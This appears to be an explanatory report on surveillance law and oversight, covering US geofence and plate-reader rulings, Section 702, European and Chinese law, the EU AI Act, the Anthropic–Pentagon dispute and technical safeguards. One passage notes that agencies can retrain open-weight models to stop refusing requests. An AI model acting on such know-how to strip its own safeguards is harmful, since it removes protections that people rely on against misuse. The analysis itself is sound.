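The Supreme Court first limited the third-party doctrine for phone location data in 2018. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained, without a warrant, records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. The Court ruled five to four that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. It reasoned that people don't really choose to share this data, because a phone creates it automatically and modern life is hardly possible without one. According to Justia's summary of *Carpenter v. United States* (2018),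 the Court called its decision narrow and did not address security cameras, other business records that might reveal location, or methods used for national security.

The next major case began with the robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019. Police had no suspect, but cameras showed the robber apparently talking on a phone. Police got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. About every two minutes, Google's Location History service logged the position of each user who had turned it on. Google first gave police data, without names, on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Police chose nine of them and got two hours of their movements, including those outside the 150-metre radius. They then asked for three users' names, including Okello Chatrie's.

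In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court's majority that obtaining Location History data was a search. The data was more precise than the cell tower records in *Carpenter*. It could place a phone within 20 metres and typically logged 720 positions a day. The tower records logged an average of 101 a day and placed Carpenter only within an area of at least an eighth of a square mile.

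The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that a short record can still show who visited a psychiatrist or attended a political rally. Police can also choose which two hours they want from a record of everything, so a time limit does little to restrain them. Finally, officers can't know in advance what they will find, so what they find can't determine whether they are carrying out a search.

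The government also pointed out that users had to opt in to Location History, and that only about a third of Google's account holders had done so. The majority thought this choice meant little, because Google kept prompting users to turn it on and told some that their devices wouldn't "work correctly" without it. Nearly everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something, so the government's argument could have removed protection from emails and photos too.

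Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that a record of two hours of movements around a public place is very different from a chronicle of someone's life, and that Chatrie had voluntarily given the data to Google. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the Court's result but not its reasoning. He asked why police may follow a man for two hours without a warrant but may not look up his movements for the same two hours in a database. He would have protected the data as Chatrie's property.

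Experts disagree about how much the decision changed. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it "narrow and incremental", while Laperruque and Ringrose's *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (2026) counts it among the most important Fourth Amendment rulings of the century. For political surveillance, the most important part is probably the rejection of a minimum duration. An agency needs only an hour of data to list the phones at a protest, so a rule that protected people only after a week would not have covered such lists.

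The decision also applies to companies other than Google, which moved Location History onto users' own devices in 2025 and says it can no longer answer these warrants. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that many other apps, including Starbucks's, collect location data, and that police will now normally need a warrant to demand it.

### What *Chatrie* left open

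The Court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the warrant was valid. The lower court must examine whether each of the warrant's three steps had probable cause and a precise enough description. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in a separate opinion, would have ruled that at least the last two steps were unlawful, because officers chose whom to examine further without returning to a judge. The officers had first asked for more data on all 19 users and shortened the list only because Google insisted.

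Chatrie's lawyers argued more broadly that any geofence warrant is unconstitutional because Google must search the records of some 500 million users to find the few inside the geofence. They compared this to opening every safe deposit box in a bank because one might contain contraband. One federal appeals court has taken a similar view. If the Supreme Court agreed, Just Security notes, police could also lose the use of "tower dumps", which list every phone that connected to a cell tower, and of orders for the names of everyone who searched for a particular phrase. Police would then lose some of their best ways to investigate a crime when they have no suspect.

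The decision kept the emergency exception to the warrant requirement. It also distinguished location data from the bank records in *Miller* and the dialled numbers in *Smith*, and overruled neither case. A list of someone's donations therefore still has less constitutional protection than two hours of their movements, although the donations may reveal more about their politics.

Winning the argument may not help Chatrie. Under the good-faith exception, courts can admit evidence from an unlawful search if officers reasonably believed their warrant was valid. Carpenter lost on this ground even after winning his argument. Lawfare adds that calling something a search means only that it must be reasonable, which doesn't guarantee a meaningful limit.

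The usual remedy, excluding evidence from a trial, doesn't help people who never face charges. A protester whose name is on a list may never learn of it. If she finds out, she can sue, but damages can be as small as the $76 that Alek Schott won in Texas.

### Buying what police would otherwise need a warrant to get

In both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the government forced companies to hand over data. Just Security concludes that *Chatrie* "tells us nothing" about data an agency buys. According to Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale*, courts haven't squarely decided whether buying data is constitutionally equivalent to forcing a company to hand it over. Until they do, an agency that can afford the data can often buy it without having to show probable cause.

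The reasoning in *Chatrie* gives users a good argument that the government needs a warrant to buy their location data. If a woman keeps her expectation of privacy in her location when her weather app has the data, it is hard to see why she should lose it because the app's owner is willing to sell, since a sale doesn't make the record less revealing. But the law professor Kerr argued in *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment* (2021) that the government may buy such data without a warrant. Courts have long let police use what a private party freely gives them, and anyone else with enough money could buy the same records. Under Gorsuch's property theory, the answer might depend on the app's terms. Google had promised to protect Chatrie's data from unauthorised disclosure, but a user of another app may have agreed to let its owner sell hers.

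The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The Biden administration opposed the bill, arguing that it would deny American agencies data that private companies and foreign governments could still buy. Also in April 2024, Congress passed a law that bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but it doesn't stop them from selling to the US government.

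Other rules have similar gaps. In January 2025 the FTC ordered Gravy Analytics and Venntel to stop selling data that showed visits to sensitive places such as churches and clinics, but it made an exception for some national security and law enforcement uses. California lets residents ask all registered brokers to delete their data with one request, but this protects only the people who make it. In 2025 Montana barred its own state and local agencies from buying data they would need a warrant to demand, but a state can't impose that rule on federal agencies such as ICE.

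### Plate readers in court

Courts had almost always allowed police to search plate-reader records without a warrant, because drivers have little privacy on public roads. They relied on *United States v. Knotts*, a 1983 case in which officers used a radio beeper to follow a car. After *Chatrie*, trial judges began to disagree.

| Case | What the cameras had recorded | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|
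| *Schmidt v. Norfolk*, Virginia, early 2026 (before *Chatrie*) | Two residents' cars, 475 and 325 times in four and a half months | No |
| *United States v. Riley*, California, September 2026 | Four photographs from each of two cities | No |
| *United States v. Kyle*, Oklahoma, October 2026 | More than 50 sightings in a month, across several states | Yes |
| An Alabama case about the transport of a minor, November 2026 | The suspect's car, in a plate-reader database | No |

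The Norfolk figures come from WHRO (2026) and are lower than those in earlier reports of the lawsuit. Orin Kerr's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (Reason, 2026) describes the California ruling. The judge found that eight photographs couldn't reveal anyone's complete route or private associations, so they were nothing like the "near perfect surveillance" possible with phone data.

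In the Oklahoma case, a sheriff's deputy looked up Melisa Kyle's car, apparently only because it had California plates. He obtained a month of plate-reader sightings, followed her until she committed a minor traffic offence, and compared her account of her trip with the records. Officers later found 91 pounds of methamphetamine. KGOU's *Oklahoma federal judge rules deputy's unwarranted Flock camera searches violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports that Judge Sara Hill excluded the evidence. She acknowledged the technology's "remarkable benefits" but called it indiscriminate mass surveillance. She also found that the deputy had unlawfully prolonged the stop, so the drugs might have been inadmissible even without the ruling on plate readers.

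Mondaq's *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated The Fourth Amendment* cautions that the court might have ruled differently on a smaller search, since Hill acknowledged that plate data is less precise and less complete than phone data. At 720 positions a day, Location History would have recorded Kyle about 21,600 times in a month, more than 400 times as often as the cameras did. Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* similarly distinguishes separate observations on public roads from continuous tracking through a person's own phone. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in November an Alabama judge, Bill Lewis, rejected Hill's reasoning as unpersuasive.

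The California judge's method is hard to reconcile with *Chatrie*. He looked largely at how much the police had obtained, but the Supreme Court refused to let the answer depend on that. Michael Soyfer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, which represents the Norfolk drivers, told The Record that the justices had concentrated on what was in the database, not just on what police accessed. Judges can still reasonably conclude that an entire camera database reveals too little, but that conclusion becomes weaker as cities add cameras. Asked whether the cameras had become too intrusive, the Norfolk judge answered "not today", which suggests that the same programme could become unconstitutional if it grew.

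None of these rulings binds other courts. Smalley (2026) explains this about the Oklahoma case in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision*. Appeals courts will have more influence. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, heard arguments on plate readers in July 2026. The Norfolk drivers have appealed to the Fourth Circuit, where the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* urges the judges to consider how the cameras fit into a wider surveillance system. In 2021 the same court ruled against Baltimore's use of planes to photograph most of the city by day because police could identify people, who appeared only as dots, by combining the images with other records.

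The plaintiffs in a more limited Wisconsin lawsuit would let towns keep their cameras and use them to find stolen cars, but want judges to stop warrantless searches of the shared historical database. They allege that police in the village of Elm Grove searched their own six cameras about 250 times in three months, while outside agencies searched them about three million times. Police1's *When the camera becomes a tracker* notes that one broad search can reach thousands of networks at once, so most of those agencies probably had no interest in Elm Grove. But the village's police can't realistically check three million searches for abuse.

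### Cities that dropped their cameras

Cities can remove plate readers without a court ruling. *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) reports that more than 80 cities had cancelled or declined to renew their contracts by November 2026. Residents had protested about constant surveillance, and several police officers had used the systems to stalk women. Supporters cite studies suggesting that the cameras reduce car theft, so removing them may lead to more thefts.

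A city's decision about licence plate readers covers only its own cameras, and residents still drive past those of neighbouring towns, shops and homeowners' associations. State laws reach further. New Hampshire makes police delete plate records within three minutes unless they match a watchlist, which prevents police from reconstructing old journeys but still lets them find stolen cars. Virginia lets police keep the records for 21 days. Illinois restricts the use of plate data for immigration enforcement, but a state audit in 2025 found that Flock, a company that supplies the cameras, had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois cameras, so someone has to check the access logs to enforce such limits.

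### Section 702 and searches for Americans

Intelligence agencies work under different rules. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets them collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write yearly certifications that describe the kinds of intelligence they want. A special court reviews the certifications and the procedures for choosing targets, but it doesn't approve each target. There were about 292,000 targets in 2024.

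The government may not use Section 702 to target Americans, or anyone inside the United States. But if an American emails a foreign target, intelligence agencies collect that email too. FBI agents can later search the stored messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant. Critics call this a backdoor search, because reading the same messages in an ordinary criminal case would require a warrant.

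The law lapsed on June 12, 2026, after Congress failed to agree on a renewal. The main point of dispute is the warrant requirement. Collection has continued because certifications the court has already approved remain valid until March 2027, and companies must comply until then. Unless Congress renews the law, the agencies will eventually have to find another legal basis or give up the collection.

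Supporters of a warrant requirement point to past abuses. Court opinions released in 2023 showed that FBI staff had searched the database for 133 people arrested in connection with the protests after George Floyd's murder in 2020, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In the case of Agron Hasbajrami, who had tried to join militants in Pakistan, an appeals court ruled in 2019 that searching the stored data could require its own justification under the Fourth Amendment, separate from the justification for collecting it. A trial judge then found that warrantless searches for his communications had been unconstitutional, but she admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception.

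Intelligence officials reply that the government collected the messages lawfully and that agents should be able to look at what they already have. An agent who finds an American company's address in a foreign hacker's messages may want to warn the company within hours, before there is probable cause. Many of the people agents look up are victims rather than suspects. The FBI also has access to data on only about 3 percent of the targets. After internal reforms and a 2024 law that tightened the rules, its reported searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to about 5,500 in 2024.

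Supporters of a warrant rule argue that it could include exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent, and that the next FBI leadership could relax internal reforms. In 2023, three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board wanted the special court to approve access to the results of searches for Americans, and two disagreed. A proposal for a warrant failed in the House in April 2024 on a 212–212 tie.

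The drop in searches may also partly reflect what the FBI counted as a search. In 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general described a tool that let FBI staff filter a target's messages by who had sent or received them. An analyst could use it to pick out an American's messages, but the FBI hadn't been counting this as a search. As analysts ask software broader questions, such as who in a set of messages seems likely to help a target, it will be harder to say which Americans they have searched for.

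### Necessity and proportionality in Europe

European courts usually focus less on whether surveillance counts as a search than on whether the state can justify it. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects private life and correspondence. A state may interfere with this right only if the interference is allowed by a sufficiently clear law, has a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The interference must also be proportionate, meaning that its benefit must justify the harm and no milder measure should be enough.

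In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), campaigners and journalists used the Snowden documents to challenge Britain's bulk interception of internet traffic. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk to find unknown threats. But it held that they need safeguards at every stage, because the intrusion grows as they move from collecting messages to applying search terms, reading the results and passing them on. The court found that Britain had broken the European Convention on Human Rights because a minister, not an independent body, approved the warrants, because the applications didn't describe the categories of search terms, and because analysts could use search terms linked to a named person without prior internal approval.

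One judge warned in a partly dissenting opinion that the ruling would open the gates to an electronic "Big Brother" in Europe. He objected that the court had accepted mass collection and asked only for better procedures. The benefit of the court's approach is that it also covers what agencies do with data after collecting it.

The European Court of Human Rights was stricter about face recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Nikolay Glukhin had staged a one-man protest on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, apparently used face recognition to identify him, and arrested him a few days later. A Russian court fined him for demonstrating with a quickly assembled object without giving notice.

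The judges held unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. He had endangered nobody, so identifying him in this way met no "pressing social need". They considered live face recognition particularly intrusive and said a state needs detailed rules and strong safeguards to use it. They did not rule out its use against serious crimes. The judgment did little for Russians, because Russia had left the Convention system in 2022 and no longer carries out the court's rulings.

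### The EU's AI Act

The European Union wrote more specific limits into its AI Act, which became law in 2024. Since February 2025 the Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions for three purposes:

- finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
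- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, the country must have passed its own law to allow it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. None of these exceptions would have covered Glukhin's protest with a cardboard figure.

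The EU AI Act's ban on police use of face recognition covers only live recognition. Police can record a crowd and identify people afterwards, which the Act classifies as high-risk but doesn't forbid. In 2025 Hungary banned the Budapest Pride march and allowed police to use face recognition on people who attended. Critics said this broke the Act, though that depends partly on whether checking images soon after the event counts as "live". More than 100,000 people marched anyway, and police announced they wouldn't fine them.

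The Act also bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. The ban doesn't stop a system from supporting a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. It also generally doesn't cover forecasts of where crimes will happen, such as PredPol's. Other provisions ban building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, and using faces or other biometric data to infer people's political opinions.

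High-risk systems are legal but come with duties such as testing for accuracy, keeping logs and ensuring human oversight. For police, these include getting approval for many retrospective face searches. The EU postponed the duties in July 2026, after government and industry asked for more time because technical standards weren't ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to most uses in policing, migration and the courts, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Until then, police can use such systems without meeting the Act's requirements for them, though data protection law and the Convention still apply.

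The largest exemption is for national security. The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs it. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU had limited power to regulate these uses. An agency that uses the same tool for ordinary policing has to follow the Act, but outsiders may find it hard to check which purpose the tool served. The European Convention covers intelligence agencies, as the British case showed, but someone usually has to discover the surveillance before a court can review it.

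### Britain's rules

Britain has left the EU, so the AI Act doesn't bind its police. No British law deals specifically with live face recognition. Police rely on their general powers, together with data protection, equality and human rights law, and national guidance.

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition after the force scanned him while he was shopping and again at a protest. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour, mainly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also failed to check properly whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the court found that the intrusion on Bridges was proportionate, since the benefits were real and the effect on him was small. Police could therefore resume using the technology once they had written clearer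 policies.

That way of measuring harm favours mass surveillance. The effect on each passer-by may be tiny, and the judges said multiplying it by the number of people wouldn't change the balance. But three million brief scans might change how people behave at protests, and no single passer-by's case would show that. In late 2026 the government set out plans for new rules and oversight of police face recognition, after consulting on a dedicated legal framework.

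The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 explicitly allows British intelligence agencies to collect data in bulk. A minister must approve a bulk warrant, and a senior judge must then review the decision, a system called the double lock. In 2024 Parliament created lighter rules for large datasets in which people have "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy, such as public social media posts. The agencies had complained that the full procedure made it hard to use even widely available data for training AI.

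But the lighter rules are based on the assumption that a dataset's sensitivity depends on its contents when an agency collects it. Posts that are harmless individually may become sensitive only after analysis, for example when a language model uses them to identify an anonymous writer.

Britain's intelligence agencies have their own section of the country's data protection law. It gives people some rights over automated decisions, but the agencies can set aside most of the section's rights and principles where national security requires it. A certificate signed by a minister is conclusive evidence that an exemption is necessary, although people it affects can appeal. A 2025 law lets ministers bring some joint work between police and intelligence agencies under the same rules, so some police data could move to this looser regime.

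### China's data law and the state

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 resembles European law in many ways. Companies need consent or another legal basis, must collect as little data as possible, and can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of yearly revenue. Cameras that identify people in public must be necessary for public security and be marked with clear signs. Under rules from 2025, companies generally can't make face recognition the only way to verify somebody's identity.

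These protections can work against businesses. Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that wanted to scan visitors' faces, and in 2021 a court ordered it to delete his facial and fingerprint data.

The law also applies to state bodies, which may not collect more data than their legal duties require. But they don't need consent to collect data for those duties, and they don't have to tell people about the collection if doing so would interfere with their work. When a state body breaks the law, its superiors or the data regulators can order it to correct the problem and discipline the officials responsible, but the large fines are for companies. Other laws require companies and citizens to support intelligence work and to give data to security agencies that follow the approval procedure.

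The main weakness is that no independent body enforces the limits. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and the state that runs the cameras also employs the officials who decide what is "necessary" for public security. A Uyghur detainee couldn't have used this law as Guo did, since the authorities in Xinjiang apparently ignored even the constitution's rule on arrests.

### Collection has more rules than analysis

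A police force that has lawfully kept a year of street footage might buy new software and search all of it for the faces of people who attended a demonstration. Under US law, this probably wouldn't require a warrant. *Chatrie* concerned police obtaining data from a company, whereas here the police already have the footage. A lawyer could argue that the new search reveals movements nobody could have reconstructed before, and could cite the Court's warning about a "virtual panopticon". The lawyer could also cite the Hasbajrami rulings, which treated searching stored data as a separate event from collecting it. But those rulings concerned private messages, and people in a street have a much weaker claim to privacy.

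Most rules on bulk interception, warrants and consent apply when an agency acquires the data. Once software can reanalyze all of that data whenever an official has a new question, a single approval may lead to thousands of uses that no judge considered.

In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the use of Palantir software by police in Hesse, who were searching and connecting their own databases with it about 14,000 times a year. The court held that automated analysis can be a separate intrusion, even if police obtained every record lawfully, because joining the records produces new knowledge about people. The more data the software can use and the more complex its methods, the stronger the reason police need. For the most far-reaching analysis, they need evidence of a specific danger to something as important as life or liberty. The court struck down Hamburg's law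 on such analysis and gave Hesse until that September to rewrite its own.

The EU's highest court has also limited how authorities can analyze data. In 2022 it reviewed a system that checks air passengers' booking data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. Human reviewers had rejected at least five in six of the system's automated matches in 2018 and 2019. The court said that authorities must set the criteria in advance and can't use self-learning software that changes them without human review. It reasoned that such software might leave a passenger unable to find out why the system had flagged her or to challenge the result.

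Limits of this kind would be useful against political surveillance because they apply to the questions officials ask as well as to the data. They are also harder to enforce, because often nobody outside an agency can see what its analysts search for in their own systems, whereas a phone company knows when police demand its records. Police in Hesse still use the software under a revised law, and a citizen whose name appears in the results will usually find out only if officers act on those results.

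## Company restrictions, technical safeguards and oversight bodies

A company can refuse to let a government use its software for surveillance that the law does not prohibit. Anthropic did this in 2026, and the US government tried to bar the company from federal and defence work.

### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks targets on its own.

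In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. His example was that agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought fully autonomous weapons might eventually be critical for defence, but that current models weren't reliable enough to run them.

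The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the break in detail. On February 24, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei refused, and pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

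On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and banned military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He formalised the designation on March 3 under two statutes.

The two sides were still negotiating on March 4, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei that they were "very close". According to thezvi's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, the only change Michael still required was to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". The email raised this change right after discussing the section on bulk collection, so the phrase probably concerned surveillance law. If so, the change could matter a lot, because the first wording suggests that the military needs a law that permits what it does, while the second may allow anything that no law forbids,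 such as analysing data it has bought.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under one of the statutes go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The statute at issue, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin held that Congress had aimed it at covert attacks, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by arguing stubbornly over a contract. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond before acting.

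The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after the announcement. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company can't access or alter a model once the military has installed it. The government also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

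The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2-1 on September 25. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". He held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

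Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress wanted to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

The statutes' wording explains much of the difference, but the judges also emphasised different facts. Lin called the two limits purely contractual, because Anthropic can't see or block what the military does with an installed copy. Katsas worried about what the company might train into the next version. At the hearing in May he said AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Lin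 noted that the military and its contractors test every new version before using it. Tests can miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances, but any company's model carries that risk.

The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Claude from defence contracts, while Lin's order protects much of Anthropic's other business. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*), and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

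The government had appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration appeals ruling that blocked Pentagon action against Anthropic* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, written after the September ruling, reports no further action in the California case since Lin made the injunction permanent.

### Who should set the limits

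The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can replace a president or a legislator but not Anthropic's executives. Thayer (2026) writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, for the America First Policy Institute, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A future supplier might also have worse reasons to refuse, such as protecting its sales in a hostile country.

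Anthropic's best argument is that refusing to sell something is not the same as directing military operations. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that his two limits covered only broad kinds of use. He had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

In practice, "lawful" often means what the executive's own lawyers consider lawful, and they may decide in secret. The NSA's phone records programme ran for years before an appeals court ruled in 2015 that Section 215 didn't authorise it. A contract for "all lawful uses" probably wouldn't have stopped the programme before that ruling.

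The democratic argument is a strong reason to let the Pentagon buy from another supplier, which both Lin and Anthropic accepted, but a much weaker reason to penalise a company's unrelated business. Limits set by Congress would be better than a supplier's because they would bind every agency and company, and voters could change them. A company can also drop its own limits, as Google did in February 2025 when it deleted a public promise not to build AI for surveillance that violates international norms.

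### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allowed use for "all lawful purposes" but prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. This left open how much constrained monitoring would be acceptable.

After criticism, OpenAI added a clause on March 2 saying that the system shall not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The new text explicitly covers commercially acquired personal data, the example Amodei had given four days earlier. The Pentagon also affirmed that the NSA and its other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

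The clause uses the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", so it may not cover Americans whose messages an agency collects while targeting foreigners. It also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it bans only what the law already bans. The clause binds the Pentagon, but the FBI, ICE and local police do much of the surveillance inside the United States. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's muddled messaging had only raised more questions.

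Google did not publish its agreement for classified work. The Information reported in April 2026 that the agreement allows "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

| | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's contract | Google's contract, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | Mass surveillance of Americans prohibited | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | Not intended for domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control" |
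| Purchased data | Amodei's main example of the danger | Explicitly included | Not mentioned in the reported passages |
| Checking by the company | Impossible once the military installs the model | Cloud service with OpenAI's own filters and security-cleared staff | Google must help adjust its filters if the government asks |

OpenAI's terms are clearer than Google's, and because OpenAI runs the model in the cloud, it has a way to detect violations, which Anthropic lacked. But a filter may not be able to distinguish a list of a foreign spy's movements from a list of a trade unionist's. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, welcomed the new wording but said that the world shouldn't have to rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies.

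### When another supplier is available

Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If five companies could do a job and each had an independent 80 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all five refused would be only 33 percent.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make refusal even less effective. An agency can run one on its own computers, where the developer can't monitor its use, and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Sorting and translating intercepted messages doesn't require the best model, so company limits probably can't prevent a determined government from using AI for these tasks.

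Company restrictions can cause delay. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, though Unit 8200 moved its recordings off Microsoft's servers within days. A refusal matters more for work that only the best models can do. It can also influence competitors, and Anthropic's objection to purchased data may well have contributed to OpenAI's March clause. The designation discourages other companies from refusing, because they now know what they could lose.

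### Five technical safeguards

A contract depends on people keeping their word, but engineers can also build systems that make some abuses difficult or impossible.

*End-to-end encryption* scrambles a message on the sender's phone and unscrambles it only on the recipient's, so the company carrying it can't hand over readable messages. Agencies can't read such messages in bulk and have to get into phones or conversations one at a time, either with spyware or by joining the chat, as undercover agents did in Minnesota. Encryption still leaves metadata, although a company can choose to keep very little. Signal has answered subpoenas with little more than the dates when an account was created and last connected. Governments can also oppose the encryption itself. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from new British users after the government reportedly demanded access.

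*Deletion limits* stop officials from reconstructing the past of someone who has only just attracted their attention. They fail if the information survives in backups, in another agency's files or in conclusions that software has already drawn from it. An agency can encrypt each day's records with a separate key and destroy the key on schedule, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups. However, deletion also means that detectives lose evidence of crimes that come to light late.

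*Purpose-bound access* means that the software releases a record only for an approved reason, such as a particular robbery investigation. This prevents casual snooping and makes it harder to reuse data for other purposes. But it depends on users making honest entries and on the software checking them. A system that accepts any entry, as the IRS's did with addresses, provides almost no protection.

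*Tamper-evident query logs* record who searched for what, in a form that nobody can secretly rewrite. The software uses a hash function *H*, which turns any data into a short code that changes unpredictably if the data changes. Each log entry gets a code that also depends on the code before it:

code*ₙ* = *H*(entry*ₙ*, code*ₙ*₋₁)

Altering an old log entry changes every later code. If a court stores the latest code each evening, it can detect any change to earlier entries. But the log can't block an improper search, and it misses searches that bypass the software. Somebody also has to read it. In 2005, a review of NSA logs found within four days that a new user had looked up six of his former girlfriend's email addresses. Logging alone didn't stop the Florida officer who tracked his estranged wife's car.

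*Private set intersection* lets two organisations find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum proposed using it for police work in 2014. In 2010, the FBI collected about 150,000 phone numbers from cell towers to catch two bank robbers, although it needed only the numbers that appeared near several of the robberies.

Suppose two police forces want to compare lists of number plates. Software turns each plate into a number *g*. The first force raises its numbers to a secret power *a* and the second raises its numbers to a secret power *b*, each keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. They swap results, and each force applies its own secret power to the numbers it receives. Because (*gᵃ*)*ᵇ* equals (*gᵇ*)*ᵃ*, a plate on both lists ends up as the same number.

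Suppose the prime is 23, a plate is converted to the number 3, and the secret powers are 5 and 7. Each step raises the number to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. Applying 5 and then 7 gives 13 and then 9, while applying 7 and then 5 gives 2 and then 9. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work out the secret powers and reveal the other plates.

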